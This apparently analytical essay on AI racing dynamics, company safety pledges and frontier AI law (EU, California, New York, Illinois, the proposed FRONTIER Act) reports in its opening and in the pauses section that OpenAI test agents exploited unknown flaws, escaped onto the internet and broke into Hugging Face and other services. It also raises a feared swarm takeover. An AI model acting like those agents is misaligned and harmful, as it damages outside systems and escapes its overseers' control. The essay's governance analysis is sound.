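The July break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI tried out GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents exploit software flaws. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* relays OpenAI's account. OpenAI had set the models to refuse less than usual. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server on the test network, reached a machine with internet access, and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

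The break-in shows what haste can look like, though it wasn't misuse. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. The company estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the runs it covers, which a rival could save by going without it.

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They say that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace. They don't ask for a pause, and they don't agree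 on everything. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

The letter is decent evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure of the dilemma. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't resist that pressure, since companies also have an interest in believing that none of them can stop alone.

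Then some of them did stop.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The July break-in, and signs that its Astra model might be critically good at hacking |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got limited access to the internet |
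| Anthropic, November | The start of pre-training, the long first stage, for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause and disclosed this three weeks later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, and some agents escaped onto the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has repaired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

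Amodei (2026), the CEO of Anthropic, also argued for slowing down together in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable swarm with the motives of the July agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He wrote that milder incidents had also happened at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the July break-in had been its own.

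Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of AI development, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The other two require agreement between companies or between governments, and some forms of cooperation between rival companies are legal only with government help.

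Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff shortly before that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). After the essay, he promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would limit misuse by customers, but companies that kept training in private would still be racing each other.

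Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, dissented from the call for the whole industry to slow down. In the trust game, one open dissenter among a handful of developers can make the others hurry. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump also refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". His reasoning follows the same dilemma, with states in place of companies.

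### Why did companies stop alone?

If developers were playing the dilemma exactly as written, none would have stopped. So the pauses count against the simplest version of the theory.

OpenAI's two pauses are easier to explain. Both followed failures of its own security, and a company whose agents are breaking into strangers' computers has selfish reasons to fix the problem, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. In the games' terms, those risks had lowered the payoff of 4. Even so, according to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI says the September pause did real harm to its competitive position, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In this respect, it is like a player in the trust game who has to guess q.

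Anthropic's delay is harder to explain away, because the company reports no incident behind it. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The prospectus for the company's stock-market listing had mentioned a delay in October, and since a false statement there carries legal risk, the author believes that something really was delayed. He also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Investors apparently didn't expect the six-week delay to cost much.

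They may have been right. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, even a developer that stopped completely would fall behind by about 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 points in six weeks. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 last summer was five points. The race model explains pauses of this size better than the dilemma does, because its teams choose some safety in most cases, though less than they would if they weren't racing.

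According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. If so, a company can give up a significant advantage without a rule requiring it. But Anthropic held back a release, and a developer can keep building on a model that it doesn't sell.

Anthropic's own figures give a rough measure of how much competition weakens restraint. In November the company said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei, its chief executive, wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is about a fifth as long. Competition may not explain the whole gap, since Anthropic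 calls the 14 days an experiment and says it may lengthen them.

The difference between a 14-day wait and a wait of 60 to 90 days would matter if AI came to drive its own progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead from the take-off of self-improvement to the level of capability that worries him. Over six generations, the shorter wait adds up to 84 days and the longer one to between 12 and 18 months. He considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop altogether.

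Companies will pause for weeks on their own when the reasons are strong and they lose little by it, but none has yet stopped training for long enough to fall behind its competitors.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics think that developers talk themselves into racing. This can happen in the trust game, where the best choice depends on what each player expects the others to do. An executive who keeps hearing that rivals will never slow down may revise q from 60% to 40% and start to hurry. His rivals will notice and hurry too, which makes the prediction true. In the dilemma, talk makes no difference because hurrying is the better choice whatever anyone expects. Talk of enemies could also raise e in the race model.

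A developer's actions can have the same effect as its statements. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends a "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. In the first game, this amounts to a reward for care, which would have the same effect as the fine if it were worth more than one point.

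But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into both races at once, which is a bad bargain if the "top" isn't safe enough. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators shows that imitation happens, but it took only a day's publicity and required little sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of whether rivals would copy a six-week delay. While Anthropic's next model waited, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and by late November Google had released Gemini Neon, which thezvi thought could be very good (*AI #196*).

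The objection is a good reason to choose words carefully, because saying that rivals will never stop encourages haste, while saying that they would stop if we did encourages an offer to stop. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the July letter partly because it helps to make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, which could raise q in the trust game. But kinder words won't remove the commercial rewards for being first. If those rewards are large enough, developers are in the dilemma, and offering to slow down if everyone else does commits them to little. Tech Trenches criticized an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, on the grounds that Anthropic would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always refuse.

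## What do companies' own promises achieve?

AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if their models become dangerous. These promises are more specific than an offer to slow down if everyone else does. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

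A framework links a capability threshold to a test and a safeguard. Anthropic's rule on weapons, for example, sets the threshold at a model that could help people with modest resources and expertise make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic tests each new model for the relevant knowledge and skills. If the model crosses the threshold, or Anthropic can't tell whether it does, the company has to protect the model's weights better against theft and run classifiers, which are programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic first switched on these safeguards in May 2025.

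The design lets a company commit itself to an expensive safeguard before it knows when the danger will arrive, but its weak point is the test for that danger. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low. Passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, though, because it doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

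### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, governments tried to spread the idea to the whole industry. At a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea secured safety commitments from 16 companies, and the number of signatories later reached 20. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The companies had no common definition of the thresholds, as Tech Monitor noted at the time, so each could set its own.

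In late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two signatories, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), had none in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Z.ai nevertheless released the weights of GLM-5.2 that June.

The twelve published frameworks lack substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria, and the median score was about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every other company would score 54%. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

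### One decision in February 2026

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 shows what happens when a model comes close to a threshold, in this case the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed that threshold, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing aims its makers didn't intend and explained how the company had reduced them.

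On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk of the model committing sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Readers got some of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have triggered, without Anthropic having to say that the model had crossed it.

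Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one, in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February. The new threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic may not be far from it. METR's estimate of the company's recent speed-up is also a doubling, though it uses a different baseline and has a wide margin of error. Crossing the new threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its published roadmap, but the company says those goals are not hard commitments.

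Anthropic set the threshold, ran the tests, judged the result and then rewrote the rule. Its judgement about Opus 4.6 may well have been right. But Williams and Freund explain that the company recognised its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities outgrew the company's ability to follow the safety procedures. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before Anthropic rewrote the policy, still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards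 that kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 has no such pledge. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections whatever its rivals do. Stronger protections, such as security that could stop a state from stealing the weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund read the new policy as a promise to adopt these only if other companies do or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

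Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem: if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that no single company can put some of the safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research organisation, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to act before it needed such safeguards, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

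Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He grants that it was easy to get a different impression. One critic replies in the comments that Anthropic employees had never told him the commitment depended on rivals, so he considers the change massive. Both have a point, because the earlier policy stated the pledge in its opening lines but put the exception in a footnote.

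In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi (thezvi) thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he prefers an open retreat to a silent one. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to a similar view. They doubt Anthropic would ever have paused, and fear that keeping the pledge to do so would have tempted it to play down each new model's risks. In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models it uses only internally and explains why it went ahead.

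But a pause would have shown the public that one of the leading developers thought the danger was serious. People will be much less alarmed if a company reports that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway. Williams and Freund also argued that a company with this diagnosis ought to campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's later call for a compulsory waiting period partly answers that criticism.

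The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. When several companies make their pledges conditional in this way, each can cite the others as its reason not to pause.

### What independent graders found

For the institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4.0 is an A.

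| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Own framework published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. None had run a controlled experiment on how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, which fits Anthropic's complaint that such trials take too long. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and xAI's framework gives nobody clear authority to decide.

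These grades don't measure compliance directly. The institute relies mostly on what companies publish, and it says it can't verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A careful but secretive company will therefore score badly, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a political position more than a safety practice. The ranking is probably sounder than the exact scores, because the gap between the top and the bottom is wide. The evidence predates the Hugging Face break-in and the promises that followed it.

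### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

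The signatories promised four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

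None of this has legal force. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The four layers also include no capability threshold and no duty to hold back a model that fails its audit, so in that respect the companies promised less than they had in Seoul.

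There was little sign of progress for two months. On 4 October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet.

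Forming a team is easy for most of these companies because they already have one. Hiring an auditor would be a bigger change, given the index's July findings. Its value will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. This goes further than an annual audit, partly because evaluators could examine a model before it is widely used inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing a model only after a period of broad internal use.

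METR's time at Anthropic is the best public guide to what such access produces, and even there the company could redact the evidence. It is harder to tell how far OpenAI has carried out its promise. Either company could decline to invite evaluators back if it dislikes their findings.

### When a promise gains legal weight

A public pledge is not usually a contract, because the company makes it to nobody in particular and gets nothing in exchange. It can become one if the company writes it into an agreement. Suppose a hospital buys access to a model on condition that outsiders test every update. If the company skips a test, the hospital can sue. But the hospital will normally recover only its own losses, and it can give up the condition in return for a discount, even if the public would prefer that the tests continue.

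American law also forbids companies to deceive customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A developer that advertises an independent audit it never had risks such action, but one that misses an announced goal generally doesn't, unless it never meant to try. This gives company lawyers a good reason to write "we aim to" instead of "we will". It also means that Anthropic's Risk Reports may expose it to more legal risk than the old pledge did, because they make claims about present facts. Shareholders can also sue over false statements now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly.

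Promises that companies make together also carry a legal risk, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree with one another. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

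A company's promise gains force most reliably when a legislature adopts it. California, New York and the European Union have all drawn on the companies' frameworks in writing their own rules, and this may be the frameworks' most lasting achievement.

### Misuse that company promises don't reach

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model, and automated AI research. The company removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations without giving a reason, although a state-sponsored group had used Claude for hacking months before. Other rules for customers still apply, and Anthropic has firm limits on domestic surveillance, but closing an account didn't stop Mali's surveillance platform.

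Frameworks are weaker still against a developer's own people. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first switched on its stricter safeguards, it amended their security standard so that they no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Ordinary employees are subject to the company's rules, but a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model could change those rules or tell the safety team that the work was confidential. An outside auditor and an independent board committee might stop him, and the accord improves on most frameworks in this respect. The committee would struggle at Meta, though, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

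Company promises don't bind governments. A state can train its own models or download open weights. It can also persuade a developer to change its policies. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use. And if a president merged the country's developers into a national project, as in Forethought's scenario, the new management wouldn't have to keep the companies' earlier promises.

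## What does the law now require of AI companies?

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's law applies at a lower compute threshold and carries much larger fines, while China's rules focus on the content that AI services provide to the public. The American and European laws mostly require a developer to plan for disasters, publish the plan and report what goes wrong. They don't require it to get permission before training a model.

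| Law | Where the main duties begin | Start | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
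| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China, generative AI measures | Any service offered to the public | 15 August 2023 | Set by other laws; for serious breaches of data protection, up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many tasks and that other businesses can build into their products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give those businesses the information they need, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider that releases its weights under a free licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

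The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that line or learning that it will, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must protect the model and the hardware against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds details, such as a five-day limit for reporting a serious security breach like a theft of the model's weights.

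The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

### California

California's SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write and publish its own framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum level of safety. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

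The law allows changes like Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. It stops a company from quietly ignoring a rule still on its website, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep the rules vague, since a vague rule is harder to break.

The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which has a precise meaning. A model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

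- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The list of incidents is narrow, and a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, unless its agents had also deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

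Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, and must publish basic facts about each new model. But the clause on fines names only large developers, so it isn't clear what happens to a small one that doesn't comply.

Two other California bills concern those who audit or certify AI. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that takes complaints about them. SB 813, from the same year, would let the state approve private bodies to certify models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. If a body certified a model carelessly, people injured by it could be worse off than if it had no certificate, because their lawsuits would be harder to win.

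### New York and Illinois

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then amended it to resemble California's law. Illinois enacted its own law on 6 July 2026, with definitions and thresholds very similar to those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York and Illinois both give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. In Illinois, that period starts when the developer has good reason to believe the incident happened.

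Illinois is the first state to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The May 2026 text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the auditor see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid the auditor to copy them or take them off the premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

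This is stricter than the White House accord, which has no legal force. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The auditor also checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is any good, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

### China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold. A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators expect both before launch, so China comes closer to a licensing system than the United States or the EU.

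In China, providers must keep their models from producing content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. They must also protect personal data and use training data lawfully. If a provider finds illegal content, it must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content. The Interim Measures leave most fines to older laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, but regulators can order a company to suspend its service.

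The measures don't apply to a company that develops a model and uses it only internally. A Chinese developer could therefore train a very dangerous model for its own use and the measures wouldn't cover it, while a much weaker chatbot would need approval before the public could use it.

### One developer in three cities

Suppose a hypothetical Seattle developer with yearly revenue of $600 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and starts selling it in Paris, New York and Chicago in December 2026. The training compute is 20 times the EU's threshold and twice the American one, and the company is above the $500 million revenue threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the framework and audit duties in Illinois take effect a year after the others.

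| To whom | What the developer owes | From when |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Notice that the model will pass 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of knowing, so probably before training ended |
| The Commission's AI Office | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports, and a representative in the EU | The first sale in Paris |
| European customers and the public | Technical information for businesses, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | The first sale in Paris |
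| New York's Department of Financial Services | Registration, a published framework and 72-hour incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72-hour incident reports; also a disclosure statement and regular summaries of internal risks, which go to the agency | 1 January 2027 |
| The public in both states | A report on each new or substantially modified model | Launches from 1 January 2027 |
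| Illinois's agency, attorney general and public | A published framework and a yearly audit | 1 January 2028 |

The developer may owe the same kinds of duties to California. SB 53's definition doesn't require a developer to be based or sell there, though a court would probably want some connection with the state. One customer in Los Angeles might be enough. If the law applies, the framework and a report on the new model are already due, because SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

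Much of the required work overlaps. A company could satisfy all three states with one framework and one incident report, if it sends the report to all three within 72 hours. The European testing and the Illinois audit are likely to be the expensive parts.

If the company's revenue were $400 million, most of the American duties would no longer apply. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it wouldn't need a framework or an audit. Its European duties wouldn't change, because the EU's threshold depends on compute alone.

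### What the fines amount to

The EU's maximum fine for this developer is 3% of $600 million, or $18 million. Revenue of $600 million a year is about $1.64 million a day, so the fine equals

0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 days of sales

For a company with a yearly turnover of at least €500 million, the fine equals 11 days of sales. Below that turnover, the €15 million figure is higher than the percentage, so the fine is a larger share of sales.

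A fine of 11 days of sales would hurt a developer, but launching early could earn it about as much. Suppose the developer skips tests and launches six weeks early, and the new model raises its sales by a quarter during those weeks. It gains 42 × 0.25, or 10.5 days of sales, before costs. If the Commission caught only one such case in four, the expected fine would be less than three days of sales. The fine alone might not deter a developer that weighs these amounts. The Commission's power to restrict a model or order it off the European market is probably a stronger deterrent, because the company could lose far more than 11 days of European sales.

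A $1 million fine in an American state equals about 15 hours of this developer's sales. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it equals 26 minutes of sales, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The state can fine each violation separately, but a large company may still worry more about the embarrassment of a public lawsuit than about the money.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposed federal law is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill uses the same threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, but sorts developers by what they earned and spent on AI over the previous three years. The table follows the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

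| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | A report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | A framework, a yearly audit, registration and regular summaries of internal risks |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

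The Seattle developer easily passes the $50 million test, so its category would depend on whether it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. After 18 days, the fines for a single violation could equal the EU's maximum.

For the largest developers, the bill goes further than any state law. The licensed verifier has to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It reports at least every six months and examines internal use as well as sales. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce, who can suspend the model's development or use. A first emergency order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding. Anyone who wilfully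 breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Benefits are hard to weigh against risks because nobody knows how to measure the chance that a model will help to start an epidemic. A verifier who expects enormous medical benefits could justify a lot of danger. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe follows. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it removes one reason to be careful.

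The bill's wider definition of an incident is a clear improvement. It covers any theft of model weights and any loss of control, even if no one is hurt, so it would very likely have covered the July break-in.

Its rule for changing the threshold is harder to defend. The official in charge can raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it, even though better training methods are reducing the compute needed to train a capable model.

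### Should stricter state laws survive?

The bill's preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Although the clause refers to "new" obligations, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. States could still apply general laws to AI companies, regulate the people who use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy.

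An earlier draft, from June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn today's minimum for state law into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill covers fewer subjects than the draft, but its preemption clause has no time limit.

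On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed to reverse the effect of the clause. Under her "floor preemption", states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). For example, the federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state that required reports within 48 hours could keep its rule. She has not released the full text.

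It won't always be obvious which law is more protective. Illinois requires audits from companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, while the federal audit requirement depends mainly on how much a company spends on AI, so each would cover some companies that the other doesn't. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole, and companies would probably take that question to court.

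The technology industry wants one national standard, arguing that obeying many different laws is costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that federal preemption of state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

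Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave a more concrete example at a panel in Washington on 1 December, saying that some states require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they would need to do it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a real problem, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve it because it would leave age checks to the states. On frontier safety, the three state laws use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, so complying with all of them costs much less than one would expect from the number of bills. The cost could grow if more states added their own versions.

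State legislators reply that they acted because Congress didn't. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, told the panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wants states to keep their power over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety.

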